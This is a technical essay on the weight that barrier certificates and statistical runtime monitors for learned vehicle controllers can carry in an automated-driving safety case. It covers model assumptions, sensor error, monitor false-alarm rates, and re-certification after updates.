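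These assumptions also matter legally. UN Regulation No. 157, as reproduced by Lexploria, forbids a lane-keeping system from causing "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" collisions while it is active. The manufacturer has to demonstrate compliance to a technical service, which carries out tests for the approval authority. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the regulation provides two driver models for distinguishing preventable from unpreventable situations in three types of motorway event. An assessor could compare those models with the proof's assumptions. If a situation is preventable under either model but the proof's assumptions exclude it, the safety case needs other evidence for it.

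### Sensing errors and delays

The IEEE standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, according to the IEEE working group's web page, *WG*. A developer who meets the standard therefore still has to deal with sensing separately.

If the measured gap can be wrong by 1 metre and the car's own speed by 0.5 metres per second, h = s − 2v can be wrong by 2 metres. The filter then has to subtract 2 metres from h to be safe in the worst case. Delay adds to the error. When the gap is closing at 20 metres per second, a reading that is 0.2 seconds old overstates the gap by 4 metres. The filter also uses the leader's speed, and overstating that speed by 1 metre per second raises the permitted acceleration by 0.5 metres per second squared.

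*Safety Considerations in Deep Control Policies with Safety Barrier Certificates Under Uncertainty* (Hirshberg, Vemprala and Kapoor, 2020) applied this worst-case approach to a simulated racing drone. One network flew the drone, and another estimated the position of each gate from camera images. The safety filter enlarged each gate to cover every position within the assumed error. The guarantee holds only if the sensing error and the disturbances have known maximums and the drone starts clear of obstacles.

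Hirshberg and colleagues argue that the sensing error is bounded because the system looks for the gate only within the camera's field of view. But a field of view is wide, so a tight bound has to come from measurements.

An independent laboratory can compare a car's sensor readings with a more accurate reference system. The tests should include glare, spray, dirty sensors and stationary vehicles if the car is meant to drive in those conditions. A single error beyond the assumed limit refutes the assumption, while a long run of readings within the limit supports only a statistical claim about future errors.

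### Starting states and persistent disturbances

The assumption about starting states is easy to test because a recorder can store h whenever the car starts following a new leader. The assumption failed in about half the sequences in the first freeway study, so a safety case also needs evidence of recovery. Connected Automated Driving reports that the draft global regulation requires vehicles to record safety-relevant data. An authority could use those recordings if they include the gap and both speeds.

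Disturbances are harder to check because their order matters as well as their size. Suppose the proof assumes independent errors in acceleration, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second squared. At ten steps a second, most of the errors cancel, and after ten seconds the predicted speed is typically off by 0.5 metres per second. On a long hill the error keeps the same sign, and a constant error of 0.5 metres per second squared puts the predicted speed off by 5 metres per second over the same ten seconds.

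A histogram of errors from many roads could look the same whether or not successive errors are independent. A statistician therefore needs the logs in time order to test whether one error helps to predict the next. If it does, the model has left out something, such as road slope or brake temperature, and any probability bound that relies on independence no longer applies.

### Timing, software and the definition of safety

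Many proofs assume that the controller responds continuously or at a fixed frequency. Suppose h is zero, both cars are travelling at the same speed, and the leader starts braking at 10 metres per second squared just after the controller has issued a command. h falls by 5 centimetres if the next command comes 0.1 seconds later, and by 1.25 metres if an overloaded computer takes half a second. The loss grows with the square of the interval, so a laboratory should look for the longest interval, not the average.

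To check that the car runs the verified software, an assessor can first compare the file in the car with the file used in the proof. Processors can round differently, so the assessor should also give both systems the same inputs and compare their commands. Developers sometimes compress a network to make it run faster, which changes its output slightly. When t is 2 seconds, an extra 0.05 metres per second squared of acceleration lowers ψ by 0.1, which is 100,000 times the 10⁻⁶ tolerance in some solver checks. If the proof covers a safety filter instead of the network, the filter's software has to match.

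The developer defines the safe set, so no solver can determine whether it describes safety on the road. A time-gap rule covers only the vehicle ahead, so h can be 50 metres when another car is about to hit the autonomous car from the side. The rule can be too weak even for the vehicle ahead. In the earlier example, the car had a 60-metre gap and h was zero. If a wet road limited its braking to 5 metres per second squared, it would hit the stationary vehicle at about 17 metres per second.

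Crash investigators can test the safe set by calculating the barrier function h for the seconds before recorded crashes. If many crashes began with h above zero while the car's model assumptions held, the developer needs a different barrier. If the assumptions failed first, changing the barrier may not help.

### Comparing the model with the road

Tests before release can't cover every road on every day. In *A Deductive Approach to Safety Assurance*, Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024) therefore use a safety argument with two claims, that the system is safe when its assumptions hold and that it can cope when they fail. In their example of a traffic sign recognition system, the second claim relies on measures that detect a failed assumption during operation and switch the function off.

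In 2018 Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, showed how to derive such a check from a proof. They started with a computer-checked proof that one car can follow another without a collision. This was not a barrier certificate, but it depended in the same way on a model of the car's motion. Their software turned the proof into two tests:

- The controller monitor checks whether the proof allows a command before the car carries it out.
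- The model monitor checks after each step whether the equations of motion could have produced the new state.

Suppose the example car is travelling at 30 metres per second and the controller commands braking of 3 metres per second squared. After 0.1 seconds the model gives a speed of 29.7. If the measured speed is 29.9, the car braked at only 1 metre per second squared, and the model monitor's check fails.

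Fulton and Platzer prove that a learner restricted to permitted commands never reaches an unsafe state, during or after training, as long as the model is accurate. If the model monitor detects behavior that doesn't match the model, their algorithm lets the learner try any command, because the proof no longer shows that the permitted ones are safe. That reasoning is sound, but a car on a public road would need a tested fallback instead.

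The method was tested in a simple simulation of adaptive cruise control, with the trained controllers run from more than 12,000 starting states. After 100,000 training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning led to a crash from 10,492 of those states, and learning with the monitors led to none. However, the monitored car fell too far behind its leader from 12,375 states and followed it properly from only 473, compared with 72 for ordinary learning.

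In a second experiment, the simulator had a 5% chance of moving the cars two units closer together, a jump the model did not allow. After the same amount of training, the monitored controller crashed from five starting states. With a 50% chance of a jump, that number rose to 41, or 34 if the learner also earned a reward for returning to states that fitted the model. The monitor did not prevent these crashes because it can detect a jump only after it has happened.

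On a real car, the model monitor also needs a tolerance for sensor noise. If it accepts speed errors of up to 0.05 metres per second in each 0.1-second step, it can miss a braking shortfall of 0.5 metres per second squared for the whole journey. The downhill slope that left the car 10 metres too close caused an error of the same size. A monitor can detect such a shortfall only if it adds up weak evidence over many steps.

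### Betting against a certificate

Cao and colleagues published a monitor of this kind in October 2026. It tracks a stochastic barrier B, whose expected next value should never exceed its present value. Repeated rises in B suggest that this condition has failed, but a single rise proves little because random systems fluctuate.

The monitor works like a gambler who bets that B will rise. Its evidence starts at 1, and at each step it multiplies the evidence by

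E = 1 + λ·(B_next − B_now)

where λ is the size of the bet, which is zero or more. If B is 0.2, λ is 2 and B rises to 0.25, the evidence grows by 10%. If B falls to 0.15 instead, the evidence shrinks by 10%. After n steps the evidence is

M = E₁·E₂·…·Eₙ

and the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted false-alarm probability. The proof takes four steps.

1. The monitor never sets λ above 1/B_now. Since B can't go below zero, E can't either.
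2. The monitor chooses λ before it sees the next state. If the certificate is valid, the expected change in B is zero or less, so the expected value of E is at most 1.
3. The expected value of M therefore never rises, and M is a supermartingale that starts at 1.
4. By Ville's inequality, which also underlies the stochastic barrier theorem, the probability that M ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

The bound holds even though the monitor checks the evidence at every step. An ordinary significance test repeated at every step would produce false alarms far more often than its stated rate.

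For a 1% false-alarm rate, the evidence M has to reach 100. If M grows by 10% a step, it passes 100 after 49 steps, or 4.9 seconds at ten steps a second. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 147 metres in that time.

The 1% false alarm probability applies to one drive, because the evidence resets to 1 at the start of the next. To keep the probability of any false alarm in 100 drives below 1%, the developer can set α to 0.0001 for each drive. M then has to reach 10,000, which takes 97 steps at the same growth rate.

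The size of the bet doesn't affect the false-alarm bound, but it affects how soon the monitor detects a problem. To set the bet, Cao and colleagues divide the sum of recent changes in B by the sum of their squares, give older changes less weight, and cap the result. If B has mostly been falling, the bet is zero, so the accumulated evidence doesn't shrink. Without the lower weight for older changes, an early fall in B could hide a later rise.

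A simpler monitor always bets 1/B_now, which makes M equal to the current value of B divided by its starting value. This works poorly when B starts high. If B starts at 0.05 and α is 1%, B would have to reach 5 before the monitor raised an alarm, although a value of 1 is enough to mark a state as unsafe.

### Late and missed alarms

The first tests used two small mathematical systems with valid certificates. They ran each system 1,000 times from each of 1,000 starting states, for up to 400 steps, with α at 5%. With the constant threshold of 1/α, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9% for one system and zero for the other.

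They then tested two systems with invalid certificates, using a threshold that starts about 55 times higher and falls to 1/α by the last step. This threshold makes early false alarms less likely but delays detection. The first was an oscillator whose certificate became invalid when they added a disturbance from step 100 onward. The second had a learned controller and a learned barrier that was invalid from the start.

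For almost 80% of starting states in each system, the better monitor raised an alarm in more than 5% of runs. The simpler monitor did so for only 18% of starting states in one system and 24% in the other. But across all starting states, the better monitor raised an alarm about the invalid certificate in only 47% of runs in each system.

In the system with the learned controller, the evidence took about 300 steps to reach 1/α, and runs shortened to 100 steps raised no alarms. Without intervention, 42.9% of the full-length runs left the safe set. Stopping each run at its alarm lowered this to 22.7%, so more than half of the runs that would have left the safe set still did.

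The most realistic test used a simulated robot arm controlled by a large neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The researchers added faults, such as rotating the arm's commands or pushing it with a constant force, and defined a box that the arm should not leave. An alarm stopped the arm and locked its joints. The table gives the results for 180 faulty runs of up to 15 seconds, with α set to 10%. The false-alarm bounds follow from the researchers' theorem.

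| Threshold for M | False-alarm bound per run | Runs with an alarm | Runs that left the box despite the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 3.7 to 10 | 27% | 76% | 11% |
| Constant at 10 | 10% | 73% | 22% |
| Falls from 546 to 10 | 10% | 35% | 36% |

Without the monitor, the arm left the box in 46% of the runs. The best result in the table therefore required a threshold that could allow false alarms in up to 27% of fault-free runs. No false alarms occurred in 30 fault-free runs, but 30 runs are too few to rule out a rate of several per cent.

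With the rising threshold, most of the missed exits happened within 35 to 39 steps, or less than two seconds. When an alarm preceded an exit, the median warning was 2.6 seconds. A robot arm can respond by stopping and locking its joints, but a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 3.75 seconds to stop even when braking at 8 metres per second squared, and stopping in a motorway lane creates a new danger.

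### Why an alarm does not predict a crash

The monitor tests whether B rises on average when it should not, which can happen while the system is well inside the safe set. At one state of the disturbed oscillator, B was 0.1986 and its expected next value was 0.2032, a small rise but enough to invalidate the certificate. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of the oscillator's runs, yet none of them left the safe set. A push of 10 newtons set off alarms in 15 of 30 runs with the robot arm but never moved it out of the box.

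A system may also move towards danger without triggering the monitor, as long as its behaviour remains statistically consistent with the barrier condition, as Cao and colleagues state. A valid certificate with B at 0.01 in the starting state allows up to 1% of runs to leave the safe set, so one such run doesn't contradict it. The monitor also calculates B from the measured state, so if the radar consistently overstates the gap, B may look normal while the car is too close.

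Most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if its false-alarm rate is only 1%. Suppose the certificate is invalid in 1% of drives and the monitor detects half of those cases. In 10,000 drives, the monitor would raise 50 correct alarms and up to 99 false ones, so as few as a third would be correct.

After an alarm, the car should stop relying on the certificate and switch to a fallback that doesn't need the same assumptions. Engineers then must find out which assumption failed, because a rise in B could result from weak brakes, a strong wind or a software change. If the recorded drive shows that the car repeatedly slowed less than commanded, they should test the brakes first.

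## What weight a certificate can carry in a safety case

A certificate proves that, if the model assumptions hold, the car is unlikely to leave the safe set. The top claim of a safety case is that the car presents no unreasonable risk. Most of the steps from the certificate to that claim need other evidence.

### An argument for the example car

Suppose the developer wants to show that the example car presents no unreasonable risk on dry motorways at speeds up to 110 km/h. A trip lasts half an hour, and the certificate bounds the probability of leaving the safe set at 10⁻⁸ per trip. The developer splits the top claim by hazard, then breaks down the claim about hitting the vehicle ahead. The table shows the claims at the bottom of the argument.

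| Claim | Evidence | Does the certificate support it? |
|---|---|---|
| If the model assumptions hold, the car leaves the safe set on at most 1 in 100 million trips | The proof and the solver's result | Yes, directly |
| An assumption fails on at most 1 in 1,000 trips | Brake, sensor and software tests, traffic recordings | No |
| The car can't hit the vehicle ahead without first leaving the safe set | Analysis of the barrier's formula, crash reconstructions | No |
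| After a cut-in that leaves too small a gap, the car recovers without a collision | Track tests, recorded cut-ins | Only if the proof covers starts outside the safe set |
| The risk from every other hazard, such as drifting out of the lane, is acceptable | Separate arguments | No |

Cut-ins need their own claim because they are so common. At the rate in the first freeway study, a half-hour trip would include about 14 cut-ins that put the car outside the safe set.

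*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) explains that Goal Structuring Notation has a separate symbol for assumptions. Assumptions shown with this symbol need no supporting evidence, so a developer could put "the brakes deliver 8 metres per second squared" in one without having to justify it. Model assumptions should instead appear as claims, with evidence attached.

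### The bound plus the chance that an assumption fails

Let A mean that every model assumption holds for the whole trip. Leaving cut-ins aside, a collision with the vehicle ahead happens either on a trip where A is true or on one where it is false, so

P(collision) = P(collision and A) + P(collision and not A) ≤ certified bound + P(not A).

The probability of a collision is the probability of one happening while the certificate's assumptions hold, plus the probability of one happening when an assumption fails. The certified bound limits the first term because the car has to leave the safe set before it can collide. The second term can't exceed the chance that an assumption fails. If the certified bound is 10⁻⁸ and the chance of a failed assumption is 10⁻³, the total is at most 0.00100001. A certified bound a thousand times smaller would lower this total by about one part in 100,000, while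 halving the chance of a failed assumption would nearly halve it.

The rule doesn't require the failures to be independent. If ten assumptions each fail on 1 trip in 10,000, the chance that at least one fails on a given trip is at most 1 in 1,000.

About 3,000 independent trips without a failed assumption would support, with 95% confidence, a failure probability of at most 10⁻³ per trip. Supporting 10⁻⁸, the standard of the proof, would take about 300 million trips, so a developer can't expect to test the assumptions to that standard.

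The total is also far too high to be an estimate of fatal crashes. In an overview on SRI's website, the computer scientist John Rushby suggests a target of 5 fatal accidents per billion miles for self-driving cars, about half the American rate for human drivers. At his assumed average of 20 miles per hour, that is 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 5·10⁻⁸ per half-hour trip. The certificate's bound uses up 10⁻⁸ of this, which leaves 4·10⁻⁸. If an assumption fails on 1 trip in 1,000, meeting the target requires that at most 1 in 25,000 of those trips end in a fatal crash. The certificate can't show that, because its proof doesn't cover those trips.

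A fallback can reduce the second term, which is more exactly

P(not A) × P(collision if not A).

If a fallback prevents a collision on 99% of the trips where an assumption fails, the total drops from 10⁻³ to about 10⁻⁵. About 300 tests without a collision would support that 99% figure at 95% confidence, but only if the tests resemble real failures. For example, a wet road that violates the braking assumption also weakens a fallback that relies on braking.

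### Putting numbers on assumptions

Herd and colleagues build their argument on the same formula, in terms of success instead of failure. In their traffic-sign example, a network recognised 500 of 510 construction signs, which gives an expected success rate of 0.979 when the assumptions about the camera and weather hold. They judge those assumptions "very likely true with high confidence" and convert this to a probability of 0.911. They have no information about what happens when the assumptions fail, and they list an expected value of 0.5 for that case. The formula then gives

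0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5 ≈ 0.94,

but they report 0.98. Their method, subjective logic, keeps belief, disbelief and uncertainty as separate numbers. It apparently fills the gap in the evidence with a default value based on the case where the assumptions hold. The 0.98 is therefore right only if the network does about as well when the assumptions fail, and they have no evidence for that.

The formula gives 0.89 if the unknown case gets no credit. This is close to 0.896, the lower end of Herd and colleagues' 95% interval. The lower figure is much better for a safety case. Herd and colleagues also warn that no formalism can by itself guarantee the confidence it computes.

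### What a proof demands of the rest of the car

In *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022) show how a developer could divide up the permitted chance of a failed assumption. Their pedestrian example doesn't use a barrier certificate, but its proof has the same role in the argument. They allow one impact at under 10 km/h per 100,000 hours of driving. They assume that a pedestrian appears in the road once every 1,000 hours on urban roads at 50 km/h, so at most 1% of these encounters may end in such an impact.

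Their argument has a logical part and a numerical part. A machine-checked proof shows that no impact occurs if the models of the car and its surroundings are correct, and it is the only evidence for that claim. The 1% then becomes a budget for violations of the models, which set these requirements:

- The sensing system must not overstate a pedestrian's distance by more than a fixed error within its range, or place a pedestrian behind the car who is really in front.
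- The planning system must request the hardest available braking whenever its safety condition fails.
- The actuators must keep the car's acceleration within a fixed error of the request.
- Pedestrians must not move faster than a stated speed.

The violation probabilities of the three vehicle systems must add up to at most 1%. None of that 1% is set aside for violations of the limit on pedestrian speed, because Krook and colleagues leave the limit as an unsupported assumption. They acknowledge that someone must validate it for the roads where the car will drive. Until then, the 1% leaves out the risk that the real car hits a child who runs into the road faster than the model allows.

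The budget is also much smaller for severe impacts. Krook and colleagues allow one impact above 40 km/h per billion hours, which is one per million encounters on the same road. Their proof rules out impacts at any speed, so it does not show how fast the car would be travelling after a violation. Unless the developer can show that violations lead only to slow impacts, the budget for all violations falls from one in a hundred to one in a million.

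This approach reduces some of the testing effort. The developer can check much of the sensing requirement on recorded data, which remains useful when other parts of the car change, unlike data from tests of the complete car. But the example is only a sketch, since Krook and colleagues assume the proof exists and say that complex systems need case studies.

### Evidence and reasoning

Rushby (2013), in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, separates what people know about a system from how they reason about it. Software can in principle check the reasoning, but judging the knowledge takes human experience. In *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments* (2015), he proposes that assessors weigh the evidence for each basic claim and, if the evidence meets a credibility threshold, accept the claim as a premise in a deductive argument.

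In his overview, Rushby treats formal verification as one item of evidence, because it shows only that one formal model is consistent with another. A certificate would therefore count as evidence, even though it looks like reasoning because it is a proof. Other parts of the case must establish that the model matches the real system, that the specification is right, that the verified version is the one in use, that the tools are sound and that the assumptions hold.

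Rushby's example of a wrong specification is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down based on readings from a single sensor, and faulty readings appear to have led to two fatal crashes. As far as he knows, the software met its requirements, so a proof that it did would have been correct but would not have prevented either crash.

Judging each premise against a confidence threshold can hide how quickly doubt accumulates across them. A barrier theorem for a car can easily rest on twelve premises. If an assessor accepts each one at 95% confidence, the chance that all twelve are true is 54% if they are independent, and could be as low as 40% if they are not. Herd and colleagues' method shows this accumulation. Rushby's makes it easier to notice a missing premise, which no calculation with the listed premises can reveal. A developer should therefore complete the list of premises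 before calculating confidence.

### A learned controller that passed most of its tests

AMLAS is a process for building safety arguments about machine-learning components. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. Its six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data management, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the argument, and developers may have to return to an earlier stage after a failure. In reinforcement learning the controller generates its own data as it drives, so the data stage produces plans for training, testing and verification instead of datasets. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers can't see it while they work.

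The researchers tried the process on a simulated wheeled vehicle that had to reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in eight unsafe zones. The verification team ran its own random tests and then started some runs 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also used model checking, which calculates probabilities from a simplified model of the vehicle's behaviour.

| Measure | Requirement | Developers' 1,000 runs | Verifiers' 500 random runs | Model checking | 250 runs starting near the obstacle |
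|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal with energy left | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 60.4% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.9 | 15.5 | 17.5 | 23.5 |
| Collisions | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 5.8% | 7.6% |

The controller met every requirement except in runs that began near the obstacle, where it failed two of the three. Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the data stage to revise the plans. The hidden test plan was worthwhile because it revealed a problem that the developers' own tests had missed.

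Some of the passes have weak support. The requirement on unsafe zones limits the time spent in them during each run, so an average of 15.5 steps doesn't show that the vehicle met it. With 500 runs, the margin of error on 60.8% is about four percentage points, too wide to establish a success rate of at least 60%. For the same reason, 57.6% in 250 runs is only weak evidence of a failure. The average of 23.5 steps is stronger evidence, because an average above the 20-step limit means that at least one run exceeded it.

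The developer could use a barrier certificate at the verification stage of this process, as a check that doesn't depend on where the test runs begin. Imrie and colleagues also suggest that, if deployment tests fail, the developer could add a component that overrides the controller with a predefined safe action. A safety filter could be that component.

### When several items of evidence share a flaw

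Three of the four sets of results in the table agree, but they are far from independent. The model checker's probabilities came from 5,000 runs of the same controller in a simulator, so any error in how the simulator represents the vehicle would affect them. Random starting positions also seldom put the vehicle right next to the obstacle, which is where the targeted runs found the weakness.

If one simulator trains the controller, supplies the test drives and provides the solver's equations, an error in the simulator affects the barrier certificate as well as the test results. Suppose the simulated brakes are too strong. The controller learns to brake late, the test drives end safely and the solver finds no counterexample. All three results are wrong for the real car because they depend on the simulated brakes.

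An error shared by several checks can greatly reduce the confidence they provide. Suppose a car is unsafe, and each of three independent checks has a 5% chance of missing the problem. The chance that all three miss it is about 1 in 8,000. If there is also a 1% chance that a shared simulator error makes all three miss it, the total rises to about 1 in 100. More checks in the same simulator can't bring it below 1%, but a brake test on a track can.

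Redundant parts raise a similar issue. Suppose a camera and a radar each fail on 1% of trips and the car needs only one of them. If the failures are independent, the car is blind on 1 trip in 10,000. If both sensors always fail together, for example because of heavy spray, it is blind on 1 trip in 100.

In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021), Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues estimated during operation how likely each assumption was to hold, then combined the estimates. They tested this on a simulated car climbing a hill and an underwater vehicle following a pipeline, with two assumptions each. The product of the two estimates predicted safety better than either estimate alone, but it differed from the actual rate of safe outcomes by an average of 13 percentage points for the car and 11 for the underwater vehicle. Such estimates could help a car decide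 when to switch to a fallback, but they are much too coarse to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) asks developers to search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, and to record how they dealt with each one. The templates by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) distinguish defeaters that undercut a claim from those that rebut it. A shared simulator would undercut a certificate's claim by weakening the reason to believe it. A recorded trip on which the car left the safe set while every assumption held would rebut a claim that the car never leaves that set.

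### Published safety cases

No published safety case appears to use a learned barrier as evidence. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) list earlier cases for learned driving components: trajectory prediction in Baidu's Apollo software, reinforcement learning on Quanser's self-driving vehicles, and SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system. They don't mention a barrier certificate in any of them. The Quanser case is the closest match to the example car, but according to Imrie and colleagues it applied only three stages of AMLAS, after the component already existed. Companies may have unpublished cases that use barriers.

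Reinforcement learning is hard to fit into a safety case even without a barrier certificate. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, proposed a high-level argument that the system is always either in a safe configuration, moving safely to another one, or failing safely, but they left the supporting evidence for later work. Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, still describe such cases as hard to build. They demonstrate their framework on three applications for small drones.

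### The case for certificates

A certificate's main advantage is that it covers states nobody has tested. Rushby reports hearing of a set of scenarios in which 26 cases covered half of all pedestrian accidents and another 5,287 covered the rest. A test programme will probably miss some of the rare cases in such a set. However, a certificate covers only states the model can represent. A model whose only variables are a gap and two speeds has no state for a mattress lying in the road, so the developer still needs scenario tests to find what the model omits.

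A certificate also states its premises, so the engineers had a list of possible causes to check when the RAV4 broke its distance rule. A total of crash-free miles provides no such list. But a published proof can omit a premise, as Barhoumi and colleagues' proof did with braking, so an assessor should try to construct a counterexample before accepting the stated premises as complete.

An assessor can also repeat the check. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) counts the documents behind the evidence as part of the safety case. For a certificate, those documents would include the barrier, the controller's weights, the equations of motion, the solver's version and the exact query. With the small networks in published studies, rerunning the query often takes minutes or hours, while repeating a road test can take months. But a rerun repeats any mistake in the equations of motion, so it is better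 for the assessor to write them again from independent measurements.

### The case against

The most serious objection is false precision. A figure of 10⁻⁸ on the front page of a safety case suggests a level of safety that the assumptions can't support. The developer can avoid this by reporting the total, 10⁻³ in the example, next to the bound. The bound is still useful for comparing two designs that rely on the same assumptions. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) similarly suggests that confidence calculations in general may help with comparisons even if they can't give an absolute probability for the top claim.

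Certificates prove narrow properties. Keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead is a small part of driving, and braking hard to keep that distance could cause a crash from behind. A developer can add barriers for other hazards, but the car then needs a command that satisfies all of them at once. Krook (2022), in *Formal Methods and Safety for Automated Vehicles*, found that engineers have difficulty anticipating how several desired properties interact. Proving each property separately therefore doesn't prove that the car drives safely.

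Most certificates also leave out perception, although perception errors caused most of the crashes that still occurred with the barrier in Xiao and colleagues' simulations. A developer can include a maximum sensor error in the proof and measure whether the car stays within it. Rushby suggests starting by generating scenarios from a known virtual world, comparing that world with the one the car's software reconstructs, and adding disturbances such as obscured lane markings until the two diverge. That would reveal weaknesses in the software, but the error limit has to come from measurements on real roads.

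On balance, a certificate can fully support the claim that the controller is safe within its model, and tests alone could hardly replace it. The certificate can't make up for weak evidence about brakes, sensors or other drivers.

### After retraining or a software update

A certificate belongs to a particular combination of controller, barrier and model. What the developer has to redo depends on which of these changes.

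| Change | Effect on the certificate | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained controller without a filter | No longer applies | A solver check of the new controller, and fresh test runs |
| Retrained controller behind an unchanged filter | Still applies | Tests that the filter receives every command and responds in time |
| New barrier, threshold or response parameter | No longer applies | A solver check and new driving tests |
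| New perception software | The proof stands, but its limit on sensor error lacks support | Measurements of sensor error and delay |
| Different brakes or tyres | The proof stands, but its braking figure lacks support | Brake tests |
| New roads or weather | Applies only if the model assumptions hold there | Tests of every assumption that the new conditions affect |

After retraining, the developer can first check the new controller against the old barrier. If the solver finds no counterexample, the old barrier is still valid. If it finds one, the developer has to train a new barrier or change the controller. Certifying a filter avoids this work, so a developer who expects to update the network often has a strong practical reason to do so.

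Bloomfield and colleagues' templates include an argument that each change is adequate and that engineers have implemented and deployed it correctly. For a certificate, this means confirming that every car received the controller version the solver checked. If some cars miss an update, the fleet runs two controllers, and the developer needs valid evidence for both.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a supplier may update an AI model without the system owner's control, so the owner can't freeze the configuration that passed the assessment. A carmaker that buys its perception network should therefore block any update until it has remeasured the sensor errors.

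A safety case can also go out of date without any change to the car. Bragg and Habli argue that developers must revisit the case when its predictions about the system and its environment stop holding. For example, if more vehicles acquire automatic emergency braking, the vehicles ahead may brake harder than they did in the recordings used for the certificate. The developer would then need a new braking limit and a new proof.
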